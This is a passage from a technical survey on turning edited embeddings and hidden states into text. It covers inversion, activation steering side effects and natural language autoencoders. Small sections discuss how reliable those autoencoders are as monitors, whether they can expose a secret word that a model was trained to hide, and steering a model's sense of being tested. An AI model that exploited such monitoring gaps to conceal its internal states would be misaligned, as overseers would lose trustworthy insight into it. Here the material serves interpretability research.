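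The methods are less successful at leaving the rest of the text unchanged. Linear optimal transport scores 18 BLEU points below True CFR, and MUtE* 46 points below. Part of each gap may arise because the inverter decodes unfamiliar vectors poorly, but we can't tell how much from a baseline that uses only the vectors of real texts.

### Why high overlap can be a sign of failure

The two edits that changed the fewest gendered words have the best BLEU scores. Linear optimal transport turned the mathematician's biography into "He received her BA", which kept every detail of the degrees but left the first pronoun male. Under-intervention of this kind hardly lowers the BLEU score.

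BLEU can be calculated for this one example from the printed texts. These scores are not from the paper:

- The original biography, with no edit or decoding at all, scores 79.
- The linear optimal transport version, with "He" and "her" in the same sentence, scores 84.
- The MUtE* version, with correct pronouns throughout, scores 51.

A text can match the reference closely without containing the intended gender change, because the rule changed only three of the 27 words and punctuation marks. A method that returned the original text would score 79 here, about the same as the True CFR average.

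Saillenfest's table has no row for the reconstruction baseline, D(h), but we can roughly estimate its score. If decoding lowers the score by about a fifth, as in the True CFR row, and leaving the pronouns unchanged lowers it by another fifth, as in this example, D(h) would score in the low 60s. That would be close to the scores for the mean difference (61.00) and linear optimal transport (60.45).

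This supports Saillenfest's explanation that these two edits score well on overlap because they often leave the text unchanged. But the edits still changed many of the gendered words, though not consistently, so Saillenfest goes too far in describing them as essentially "near-identity functions". With no edit, only about 2% of gendered words would match the target, assuming the inverter preserves the original gender as reliably as it does in the True CFR row. With the two edits, 46% and 65% matched.

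The substitution rate also has weaknesses. It counts individual words, whereas the readers recruited by Avitan and colleagues judged whole biographies. A biography that includes "He received her BA" and has two correct pronouns and one wrong one therefore counts as two-thirds correct. A rate of 65% could mean that about two-thirds of the biographies changed completely or that most of them mix genders. Texts without any of the listed words don't affect the rate.

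### Did MUtE* preserve the meaning?

Saillenfest argues that MUtE* changes the structure of a text more deeply while preserving its core meaning, citing the BERTScore of 0.93. The printed examples suggest that MUtE* preserves the topic better than the facts.

The mathematician's original biography lists a BA in mathematics education from Mercyhurst College in "Eric, Pennsylvania" (presumably Erie) and a PhD in mathematics from the University of South Carolina. The biography decoded after MUtE* places Mercyhurst College in South Carolina and lists the PhD as coming from "Eric University in Pennsylvania", which appears to be invented. It keeps nearly all the original words but changes the facts about the mathematician's education.

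A high BERTScore is weak evidence that the decoded text kept the facts, because most words in one version have close counterparts in the other. The same was true of the inverters that Elaasar and Lopes tested.

The inverter is unlikely to be the only cause of the scrambling. It kept both colleges in the right places after linear optimal transport, although it added a meaningless "Tri Carolina" at the end. MUtE* must have either altered information about the places or produced a vector that the inverter decoded poorly.

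The second printed example, about a researcher in game theory, came out better. MUtE* changed both pronouns and kept the research interests recognizable, though "queueing networks" became "stochastic queueing game networks". Linear optimal transport left "She" in the first sentence and used "His" in the second. Two hand-picked examples can't show how often MUtE* alters facts, but its BLEU score is low enough to suggest that large changes are common.

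Some of those changes could be legitimate. The references differ from the originals only in overt gender words, so BLEU penalizes any subtler difference in how people write about men and women, even if the researcher edited the vectors to capture it. But moving a college to another state has nothing to do with gender, so at least some of the lost overlap comes from unintended changes.

The linear surrogate has the highest substitution rate of all the edits (0.92), even though it is an affine function and can adjust only the mean and the covariance. This also casts doubt on Saillenfest's explanation that MUtE* changes gender more often because it more closely matches the full shape of the target distribution.

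A larger average push along the mean difference can't be the reason either, because all four edits are designed to bring the source class to roughly the target mean. The edits differ in how they move individual biographies. The surrogate comes from a regression, and regression predictions vary less than the values they approximate. Its edited vectors may therefore lie closer to the average biography of the target gender, which would make the gender clearer and individual details less distinct. Measuring the spread of the edited vectors would test this.

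### Encoding the decoded text again

A researcher can check a decoded text s′ by encoding it again and seeing whether enc(s′) is close to h′, or by using a separate classifier to test whether the text has the new concept value. Saillenfest's substitution rate is a simple version of the second check. The paper doesn't report the first check.

Closeness needs a standard of comparison, because the similarity between unrelated texts varies from one encoder to another. The similarity between enc(D(h)) and h shows how close the inverter gets when there has been no edit. It also helps to ask how much of the edit reached the text:

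share of the edit realized = (enc(s′) − h) · (h′ − h) / ‖h′ − h‖²

The dot multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. A share of 1 means the text's vector moved the full distance in the direction of the edit, and 0 means it didn't move in that direction.

In the invented example of the lawyer, MiMiC moved his vector from (−1.5, 2) to (2.5, 2.5), a change of (4, 0.5). Suppose the decoded text encodes to (0.5, 2.5), which is a change of (2, 0.5) from the original vector. The share of the edit that survived decoding is then 8.25/16.25, or about half.

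Re-encoding can also help explain a mixed text such as "He received her BA". One can correct the pronoun by hand, encode both versions and compare their encodings with the edited representation h′. If the corrected version is closer, the inverter failed to find a better text, which is inversion error. If the mixed version is closer, the edit is probably too weak.

Passing the re-encoding check is not strong evidence by itself, because vec2text selects its output for closeness to the same vector. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) introduced ZSInvert, which uses a language model to propose words and keeps the sequences whose vectors best match the target. Wang and colleagues tested it on noisy vectors from GTE, another text encoder. The vectors of its texts had an average similarity of 0.96 to those of the originals, but the texts had a BLEU of 1. Vec2text, given clean vectors,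 had a lower similarity of 0.92 but a BLEU of 44. A text can therefore match a vector closely and share almost none of the original wording.

The classifier should read the decoded text rather than rely on the encoder used for the edit. It also needs testing on reconstructions, since decoded texts differ in style from the originals it was probably trained on. A gender classifier may use occupation as a clue, so it could accept a biography that changed a doctor into a nurse but kept "he" throughout. Counting pronouns that don't match the intended gender would catch some of these cases.

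The two checks are more informative together than separately.

| Is enc(s′) close to h′? | Does the classifier find the new value? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The change reached the text |
| Yes | No | The edit was too weak |
| No | Yes | The concept changed, but the inverter may have made up other details |
| No | No | Decoding failed, so the text is poor evidence about the edit |

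A text that passes both checks may still contain off-target changes. The classifier tests only for the concept, and if the edit also alters someone's profession, a text faithful to h′ should include the altered profession. To find these changes, one can list the names, places, dates, employers and qualifications in s, D(h) and s′, and look for details that are the same in s and D(h) but different in s′. For the mathematician, this comparison would have caught the misplaced college and the invented university.

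## What does text generated from an edited hidden state show?

In continued generation, researchers edit a model's hidden state and the same model then writes the text, so they do not need to train a separate inverter. Most papers call this activation steering and use it to control a model's behaviour, not to produce counterfactuals. Their results are only indirect evidence on string counterfactuals, but they include the largest studies of off-target change.

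### Where the edit goes

Steering changes some of a model's hidden states at a chosen layer, usually by adding a vector:

h → h + αv

Here v is often the mean difference in hidden states between texts with and without the concept, and α is the strength of the edit. Later layers then process the edited state as if earlier layers had produced it.

Researchers also choose which tokens to edit. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) edited a middle layer at every prompt token and every generated token. Singh and colleagues edited only the last hidden state, once for each new token.

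How long an edit lasts depends on the layer where it is made. The attention mechanism lets each layer use what the layer below computed for earlier tokens, so an edit in a middle layer stays available to later tokens, and a single edit at the start can influence the whole text. The model doesn't use the final layer's state when it processes later tokens, so an edit there affects the rest of the text only through the token the model picks next. Continued steering at that layer requires repeating the edit at every step.

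### How the edit changes the next token

The model turns its final hidden state into a score, or logit, for every token w in its vocabulary:

logit(w) = e_w · h + b_w

The model learned the vector e_w and the number b_w for each token w during training. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results. Adding αv to the final state adds α(e_w · v) to the logit of w, so tokens whose vectors point in the direction of the edit become more likely.

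Suppose a model is writing a lawyer's biography, and the next sentence could start with "He", "Ms." or "She". In this invented example, each unit of the edit's strength changes their logits by −1, 1 and 2, respectively.

| Strength α | He | Ms. | She |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| 1 | 27% | 38% | 34% |
| 2 | 3% | 28% | 69% |
| 4 | 0% | 5% | 95% |

"Ms." fits the target gender, but its probability rises and then falls as the edit gets stronger, because the edit boosts "She" even more. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proved that most tokens follow this pattern in a simplified model where each concept is a separate set of tokens. Tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower strength than tokens inside it, and the few tokens that the edit boosts most keep rising. Experiments on eleven language models supported these predictions.

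This explains why steering works only within a range of edit strengths. A weak edit leaves "He" as the most likely word (under-intervention), while a very strong one makes the model produce the same few words regardless of context. When the edit is in a middle layer, its effect on the logits also depends on all the layers above, so this formula no longer applies.

### A different question from inversion

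Suppose a model is prompted with the first sentence of Barry Wax's biography, and an edit pushes its hidden states towards women's biographies. The model may continue with "She", but the first sentence stays the same. The new second sentence also needn't mention admission to the Florida courts, because the model isn't required to reproduce the original. The output shows what the edited model would write after this opening, whereas inversion is meant to show how the whole biography would have read.

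The prompt can also counteract the edit. If the prompt already contains "Mr. Wax", the model is likely to write "he" even if the edit changed the gender encoded in its hidden states, so a masculine continuation is poor evidence that the edit failed.

### Making GPT-2 write a given sentence

One early method used a generative model to reproduce a sentence and then change it. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) looked for a vector z that would make the smallest GPT-2 write a chosen sentence when given only a start marker. They began with a random z, added it to the hidden states, and adjusted it by gradient descent to make the sentence as probable as possible, keeping the model's weights fixed.

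The test sentences were 5 to 128 words long and came from films, books, news and Wikipedia. The table gives the BLEU scores between each target sentence and the text GPT-2 produced.

| Where they added z | At every step | At the first step only |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings, before the first layer | 33.99 | – |
| Layer 6 of 12, after attention | 100.0 | 99.80 |
| Layer 7 of 12, after the feed-forward part | 100.0 | 99.25 |
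| Just before the logits | 6.72 | – |

Reconstruction is nearly perfect in the middle layers, far better than vec2text manages on long texts, but the task is easier. Vec2text must recover an unknown text from its vector, while Subramani and colleagues already had the sentence and used up to 500 optimization steps to find a vector that produces it. Their result shows that GPT-2 can generate almost any sentence when the right vector is added to its hidden states, but not that the hidden states it computes when reading a sentence contain enough information to recover that sentence.

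The method's main advantage for counterfactuals is that it reconstructs the original text almost exactly, so nearly any change in the text must come from editing z. To change the sentiment of Yelp reviews, Subramani and colleagues found vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative sentences and added λ times the mean difference to the vector of each test sentence. They measured how often a classifier detected the new sentiment and how much of the original wording remained. The paper plots these scores without listing the values, and describes the results as comparable to those of autoencoders built for the task. Methods based on unsupervised machine translation did significantly better.

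The ten printed examples show how hard it is to choose the strength. With λ = 1, a full mean difference, seven of the ten reviews were reproduced word for word, including all five positive ones. The other three had already changed at 0.5. The seven changed only at 1.5 or 2, sometimes neatly, as when "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty". But "it was delicious!" became "it was a very bad night", and a review praising both the food and the environment became "the food is bad". At 1.5, one edited review repeated the word "bitter" four times.

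Subramani and colleagues noticed that each sentence's vector is surrounded by a region of vectors that all decode to that same sentence. A small edit stays inside that region, so it doesn't change the decoded text. This may help explain why Saillenfest's mean-difference edit left so many gendered words unchanged, although vec2text decodes differently.

They also tried 19 other changes of style, such as turning active sentences into passive ones, and scored the results by BLEU-1, which counts only matching single words. The scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.83. For moving a prepositional phrase from the front of a sentence to the back, the method scored 0.82, compared with 0.40 for a fine-tuned GPT-2. The 0.82 is weak evidence that the method moved the phrase, because an unedited sentence contains the same words and would also score highly. At the low strength used, λ = 0.25, many sentences may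 not have changed at all.

### Success and coherence

Most later studies steer a model while it generates new text, so they have no original sentence to compare with the output. They score many continuations instead.

Singh and colleagues used the mean difference and MiMiC to make GPT-2 large less toxic. They fitted both edits to comments that people had labelled as toxic or not, and applied them during generation whenever the hidden state was closer to the toxic mean. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens and had an automatic classifier rate their toxicity from 0 to 1.

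| Edit | Highest toxicity per prompt, averaged | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.66 |
| Mean difference | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.00 |
| MiMiC | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.7 |

The paper defines toxicity probability as the proportion of continuations rated above 0.5 for toxicity. But 25% would be implausibly high for harmless prompts, so the reported 25% is probably the proportion of prompts with at least one such continuation.

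MiMiC reduced toxicity more than the mean difference did, but it also made the text less predictable and slightly less varied. DExperts, which needs extra training, produced less toxic and more predictable text than MiMiC, with an average maximum toxicity of 0.21 and a perplexity of 27.15. Singh and colleagues suggest that their edits may have worked less well because they fitted them to the last token of finished comments but applied them in the middle of sentences.

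*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) compares methods by plotting the coherence of the steered text against the intervention success rate, which is how often the intended feature appears in the text. Measuring both is useful because a method can easily succeed while producing incoherent text, for example by making the model just repeat "yoga" when that is the intended feature.

Some interpretability methods translate a hidden state into a list of features and then rebuild it, which could damage the text even without an edit. As a counterpart to the reconstruction baseline, the paper also tested rebuilding alone. This left coherence roughly unchanged, so the later losses came mainly from the edits. With two of the methods, logit lens and tuned lens, even the smallest edits made the text significantly worse. The paper concludes that such interventions often make the text less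 coherent and work less well than prompting the model.

### What else steering changes

Prompting also did well in the broadest recent comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 23 methods on two Gemma models. No steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting without causing more side effects overall. The table shows some of the results for the smaller model, as changes from the unsteered model on scales from 0 to 2.

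| Method | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by an LLM | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Mean difference | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

A-PSR trains its direction and varies the strength from token to token. It is clearly better than the mean difference at expressing the concept and keeping the text fluent, but its answers stray further from what the user asked. The edits in the two direct studies of gender are more like the mean difference, because researchers compute them from class statistics and don't train them on the generated text.

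Two other studies found similar drawbacks. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered answers averaged 44.0 for topical relevance and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 80 and 88 for prompted answers. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports that steering mostly failed on models trained to follow instructions, which kept answering the prompt. Both of Yang and colleagues' models had such training, but A-PSR still steered them strongly, so whether steering works on these models depends on the method.

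Edited text can be fluent and still differ in many ways from the original. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) steered three models on questions with two opposing answers, such as whether to take a small reward now or a larger one later. An LLM judge compared the steered and unsteered answers on 15 features of style and argument, including formality, use of evidence and depth of reasoning. The difference was significant in 86% of 495 tests. Steered answers were more ambiguous and contained more self-contradictions and metaphors. Perplexity was a poor measure of these changes, as its correlation with any feature was at most 0.38. So although Avitan and colleagues found that their edits barely affected perplexity, the edits may still have changed the style considerably.

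Adarsh and colleagues then added a second vector to undo one unwanted change at a time. It restored the affected feature in about 78% of cases and preserved the intended behaviour in about 93%. The 78% figure may be too high, because they selected answers in which a feature had gone from absent to strong or the reverse. Such extreme cases tend to look less extreme when a model rewrites them and a judge scores them again, even if the second vector has no effect. A similar correction might help with gender edits if researchers can name the content they want to protect.

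Ong and colleagues steered about 50 behaviours and measured how each edit affected a list of 67. In three models, 33% to 50% of the pairs they tested showed a significant effect, or 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, while random directions changed the scores by about 0.007. Most of the side effects therefore depend on the direction of the edit and are not just general damage from moving a hidden state.

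One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in these effects. Steering towards initiative, for example, also tended to produce longer explanations and less concise answers. This resembles the way an edit for gender can move a lawyer towards family law, but correlation between two concepts can't explain all of these effects. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. The similarity between two steering vectors is the same in both directions, so it can't predict these opposite effects. Finding out what a gender edit does to profession therefore requires measuring the effect, not just comparing the two vectors.

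### Separating the edit from chance

Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so two continuations of the same prompt will differ even without an edit. If an unedited run describes a tax lawyer and an edited run describes a family lawyer, we can't tell whether the edit caused the difference. Singh and colleagues and Ong and colleagues dealt with this by averaging over many samples. Adarsh and colleagues always took the most probable token, which removes chance but shows only one of the many texts each model could write.

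Another solution is to use the same random numbers in both runs. A model can choose a token by adding a random number to every logit and taking the highest total. If the edited model gets the same random numbers, its choice changes only when the edit shifts the logits enough to give a different token the highest total. *Waste Not, Want Not* (2025) proves that two models with similar probabilities agree more often when they share random numbers than when each draws its own. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) uses this method to compare models, and *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses it to write counterfactual versions of student work.

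Ravfogel and colleagues gave a model the first five words of each of 500 Wikipedia sentences and let it write up to 25 more tokens. For each continuation, they inferred random numbers that could have produced it, then reused those numbers when sampling from the edited model. Without an edit, this procedure returns the original continuation exactly, so it has no equivalent of inversion error.

The prompts were unrelated to the edits, so a precise edit should have left nearly all the continuations unchanged. None of the interventions was that precise. MEMIT, which changes a single fact in the model's weights, had the smallest effect, but it still altered 10% to 15% of the text as measured by edit distance. Steering gender with MiMiC also changed unrelated sentences, even though the random numbers used for sampling were the same.

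On relevant prompts, MEMIT often failed to make the intended change and also made unintended ones. It was meant to change the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome, but 45.4% of the new texts still placed it in Paris. In one text where the location did change, the founding date also changed from 1308 to 1108, and the founder from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian. A founder might reasonably change with the city, but the new date looks like an unintended change.

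This method comes closer to a string counterfactual than ordinary steering does, because it pairs each text with an edited version of the same text. It could even start from a human-written biography by treating it as if the model had generated it. But the result would show how the biography might have read if the edited model had written it, which is not quite the same as how it would have read if its subject were a woman.

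Edit distance can also make a small effect look large. One changed token gives the model a different context for everything that follows, so the two texts can diverge even if the edit has no further effect. The random numbers used for sampling are also tied to positions in the text. If the edited model inserts "Ms.", every later word shifts by one position and is sampled with random numbers that the original run used for a different word. To measure the edit's immediate effect, one could instead give both models the original continuation and compare their next-token probabilities at each position.

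## Can a language model be trained to put an edited state into words?

In continued generation, the edited vector stays inside the model that computed it. Researchers can also pass the vector to a second language model. Some train this model to write out the text the vector represents, as an inverter does, and others train it to describe what the vector contains.

### Putting a vector into a prompt

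An *embedding language model* is an ordinary language model with an adapter, a small network that converts an encoder's vector into the format of the model's word vectors. The converted vector can then take the place of a word in a prompt such as "Provide the text of the abstract".

*ctELM* applies this method to abstracts of clinical trials. Its encoder, bge-large-en-v1.5, represents a whole abstract as 1,024 numbers, and the adapter turns them into a single word vector for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model trains on five tasks, using vectors from 190,654 abstracts:

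- write out the abstract
- write one section of it, such as the methods
- summarize it in plain language
- list five things that two abstracts have in common
- list five differences between two abstracts

GPT-4o-mini wrote the target answers for the last three tasks. Training adjusts the adapter and a small set of extra weights in Llama to make the target answers more probable. Training the main version used 1.2 million examples and took about 13 hours on one GPU.

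Unlike vec2text, ctELM generates text in one pass, without re-encoding it to check how closely it matches the input vector. But it has a larger language model and specializes in one kind of text, so it can handle abstracts that average 304 tokens. An LLM judge scored its reconstructions 0.92 out of 1 for fluency, but only 0.34 for describing the same trial as the original. The best vec2text baseline, which decoded each section from a separate vector, scored 0.29 and 0.26, respectively.

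The typical mistakes are easy to miss. The anti-nausea drug tropisetron became granisetron, another anti-nausea drug, and 463 patients became 1,000. "Daily interruption of sedation" became "daily sedation", which is nearly the opposite treatment. Nobody had edited these vectors, so all of these errors come from inversion.

### Changing who took part in a trial

To find a direction for sex, ctELM started with 25 abstracts of trials with only male participants and 25 with only female participants, excluding sex-specific conditions such as prostate cancer. GPT-4o rewrote each abstract with the sex reversed. ctELM then trained a linear classifier on all 100 abstracts and took the direction perpendicular to its decision boundary. Each trial appears in both classes with the same disease and treatment, so this direction should carry less unrelated content than the mean difference between biographies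 of real men and women, which also differ in profession.

The team added α times this direction to the vectors of single-sex trials, rescaled the results to length 1, and had ctELM write abstracts from them. Another language model then identified the participants' sex in each abstract. The change was complete when α reached about 1 or −1. Weaker edits gave a mixture of male-only trials, female-only trials, and trials that included both sexes or didn't mention sex. A direction running from children to older adults worked similarly, and intermediate strengths produced some abstracts about people between those ages.

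These edits may be very large. If the direction has length 1, as the embeddings do, then α = 1 adds a vector as long as the embedding, and the cosine similarity between the edited and original vectors falls to about 0.7.

The team also encoded the new abstracts and found that their vectors stayed fairly close to the edited ones, though somewhat less so at full edit strength. This compares the abstracts only with h′, so it doesn't show whether a trial kept its drug, dose and disease. Many of those details had probably changed, since even without an edit, reconstructions scored only 0.34 for describing the same trial. The experiment is good evidence that decoded text can follow an edit to a concept, but it provides little evidence about off-target changes.

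### Decoding a mixture of two texts

The ctELM team also averaged the vectors of random pairs of abstracts and decoded the averages, which correspond to no real trial. Two medically trained team members saw each generated abstract beside a real one and tried to identify the real one. They chose wrongly in 22 of 50 pairs, close to the 25 expected from guessing. With abstracts generated by Vec2text, they chose wrongly in only 1 of 50 pairs, even though Vec2text was decoding unedited vectors.

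This shows that ctELM writes plausible abstracts, but not that the averaged vectors contain the details in those abstracts. Readers can often spot a vec2text failure because the text is garbled. An embedding language model may instead make up a sensible trial, so comparison with the reconstruction baseline is even more important.

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *inversedMixup*, decoded mixtures to create training data for classifiers. An older technique, Mixup, combines two training examples in a chosen proportion λ:

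h = λh₁ + (1 − λ)h₂

It mixes their labels in the same proportion. If λ is 0.7, a sentence labelled "location" and one labelled "numeric" give a vector labelled 70% location and 30% numeric. Kong and colleagues used an adapter to feed such vectors to a language model, which wrote a sentence for each one.

They could check the labels because the sentences were readable, and they found that a sentence often didn't match its mixed label. It could even belong to a class that neither original belonged to. They call this mismatch manifold intrusion, and reduced it by having the language model relabel each generated sentence.

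The decoder could also cause a mismatch by writing the wrong sentence for a good vector. To help separate the two causes, one could compare the mismatch rate with how often labels change when the same decoder reconstructs unmixed vectors.

Relabelling could also help with Avitan and colleagues' training data, in which some physicians' biographies gained nursing credentials. Changing the occupation label would make these biographies better training examples, but they still wouldn't be counterfactuals of the originals.

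### Training descriptions by reconstruction

Embedding language models learn from texts whose vectors are known, but for a hidden state there is usually no correct description to learn from. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by testing whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the state.

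A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* takes a hidden state h in place of a word vector and writes a description z. The *reconstructor* sees only z and produces a vector ĥ. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same hidden state.
2. The reconstructor turns each description into a vector, and the reward for that description is −‖h − ĥ‖².
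3. Reinforcement learning makes the descriptions with higher rewards more likely, while ordinary regression improves the reconstructor.

Both vectors have length 1, so the reward depends only on their directions. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average state. The NLAs in the paper reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

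This reward doesn't require z to be true or even readable. Two other parts of the training keep z in plain English. Before reinforcement learning, both copies train on summaries in which Claude guesses what a language model would use to predict the next token, given the text so far. During reinforcement learning, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from the style of those summaries.

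The result is a description, not a counterfactual text. For an edited state from Barry Wax's biography, a good description might mention a legal biography, a female subject and a list of practice areas likely to come next. This could reveal the change of gender, but it isn't a second biography that could be given to a profession classifier. The reconstructor also learns its own mapping from descriptions to vectors, so ĥ is not the hidden state that the original model would compute from the description.

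### Editing the description instead of the vector

A researcher can also use an NLA in the other direction, by editing the words and having the reconstructor turn that edit into a change to the hidden state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's description suggested that the next line would end in "rabbit". They changed the description to suggest "mouse", used the reconstructor to turn each version into a vector, and added the difference, scaled to a chosen strength, to the model's hidden state.

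At higher steering strengths, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the state outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it did work on Claude Haiku 3.5 at the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme planning.

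In another test, the model was asked for a random odd number, but its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. The team edited the description to say that even numbers were penalized, and steering with the difference produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme test because the edit didn't contain the answer. But the model's tendency to give even numbers is fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through the model's public interface.

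### Do descriptions follow an edit to the state?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also steered Opus 4.6 towards or away from representing its situation as a test, then checked whether the NLA's descriptions mentioned testing. On all six evaluations, steering towards this representation made such mentions more common and steering away from it made them less common, even where the model's own output never mentioned being tested.

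The layer a state comes from also affects how reliably its description names an edit. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* added vectors for 58 concepts to layer 12 of Qwen3-8B. An NLA trained on layer 24 named the added concept more reliably when given states from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24. The concept may therefore still be present in other layers when the description of one layer's state omits it.

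The test closest to a gender edit comes from Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They did arithmetic on the hidden states of single words, as in the well-known analogy between man and woman, king and queen:

h(king) + h(woman) − h(man)

This is a mean-difference edit with only one example in each class. The experiment tested 30,176 such combinations on four models, covering capitals, currencies, grammar and family words, and measured how many descriptions mentioned each word. The table gives the range across the four models and uses the king example to show each word's role.

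| Word | Role | Descriptions that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| king | starting point | 45–78% |
| woman | added | 27–34% |
| man | subtracted | almost none |
| queen | target, not in the sum | 80–87% |

Association with one of the added words does not fully explain why the descriptions mentioned the target. In cases where descriptions of the starting word's state alone never mentioned the target, 77% to 82% of descriptions of the combined state did. Among descriptions that mentioned neither added word, 91% to 95% named the target.

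This suggests that a verbalizer trained only on unedited states can still pick up a new concept value in an edited one. The starting word often appeared alongside the target, so a description that still mentions the old value, such as a man, doesn't prove that the edit failed. The test used single words, which carry no other details such as an employer or award date, so it can't show whether a description would reveal off-target changes.

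The results also depended on which token the state came from. The table gives the rates for states taken at the word itself. At the token that opens the model's reply, 54% of descriptions from the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, named the target. At the following token, which names the speaker, almost no descriptions from any model named any of the four words.

Researchers could also describe the edit, f(h) − h, instead of the edited state. Blasi Núñez and colleagues did something similar by subtracting a model's states from those of a version trained to hide a secret word. Descriptions of the difference revealed most of the 20 secret words, but "book" and "song" came up for nearly every model, whatever its secret.

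NLAs train on whole states, and a difference lacks the component that all states share, so it is an unfamiliar input. For Qwen2.5-7B, further training on differences raised the share of descriptions with the right secret word from 9.2% to 35.8% on models left out of training. For Gemma-3-12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

This method might show whether the mean difference between men's and women's biographies, used as an edit direction, encodes family law as well as gender. Nobody has reported trying this. The resulting description would need to be compared with descriptions of other directions, to catch words like "book" that appear whatever the direction. The method also couldn't show how strong an edit is, because NLAs rescale every input to the same length, so αv and 2αv would become the same vector.

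### Can a false description reconstruct the state?

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can pick out a hidden state without being true of it. Their example is a description saying that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If so, replacing the second part with a false account of the state's purpose would have little effect on the score.

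They accept that editing a description can change a model's behaviour, as in the test with odd and even numbers. But they argue that the edited words only need to make the reconstructor produce a vector in a different region of the space. They also argue that the evidence about what the state does comes from observing the model's behaviour, not from the reconstruction score.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) compared two NLAs trained on Qwen2.5-7B, one in the usual way and one starting from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false, to test how much the false summaries mattered. An LLM judge checked the claims in both NLAs' descriptions against the source texts.

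| Initial summaries | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | True claims before | True claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended up reconstructing almost equally well, even though nearly all of the second one's claims were false. Even the ordinary NLA's claims became less accurate as its reconstruction improved. These results strongly support the objection, at least for a small model.

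Reinforcement learning did remove useless content. When every initial summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. Because it was the same in every summary, it carried no information about the state. A false claim can carry such information if it varies with the text in a regular way.

The descriptions also contained some accurate information that helped reconstruction. Claude's false summaries usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each ordinary summary, which concerns the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. So a description could get the subject's gender wrong in an edited biography and still score well by describing the last word correctly.

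*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured this weakness more directly, using the reconstructor to test which of two descriptions better matched a hidden state. The reconstructor rated the NLA's own description the better match in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. But when the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it rated the original the better match only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points; chance is 50%).

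The second test may be too pessimistic, because it relies on the NLA's own description being true. If the altered claim was already false, both versions were false, and there was no reason to expect the original to give a better reconstruction. The result is still a reason for caution with gender edits, where the descriptions of h and h′ might differ in only one claim, because a good reconstruction score wouldn't show whether that claim is right.

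Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer some evidence for the NLA. Deleting a true claim about the text harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though the pattern was noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that closeness to the text would explain this equally well, since deleting a false but related claim also did more harm than deleting an unrelated one. They add that the rate of false claims stayed flat during training, whereas one would expect it to fall if the reward favoured truth.

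I would be misleading to treat every use of an NLA as equally exposed to this objection.

The objection is strongest for claims about a state's purpose, such as the claim that it serves to soften bad news. Readers of an edited biography mostly want to know which gender and profession the state contains, and researchers can test claims about those on texts where the answer is known.

### Restated input and invented detail

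In those tests, general claims were accurate more often than specific ones. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about finer details. False claims were usually related to the text. Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

A verbalizer can also achieve much of a good score by repeating the input. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a version that receives the states of 12 consecutive tokens. Its descriptions repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the source text on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, without a description, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full NLA.

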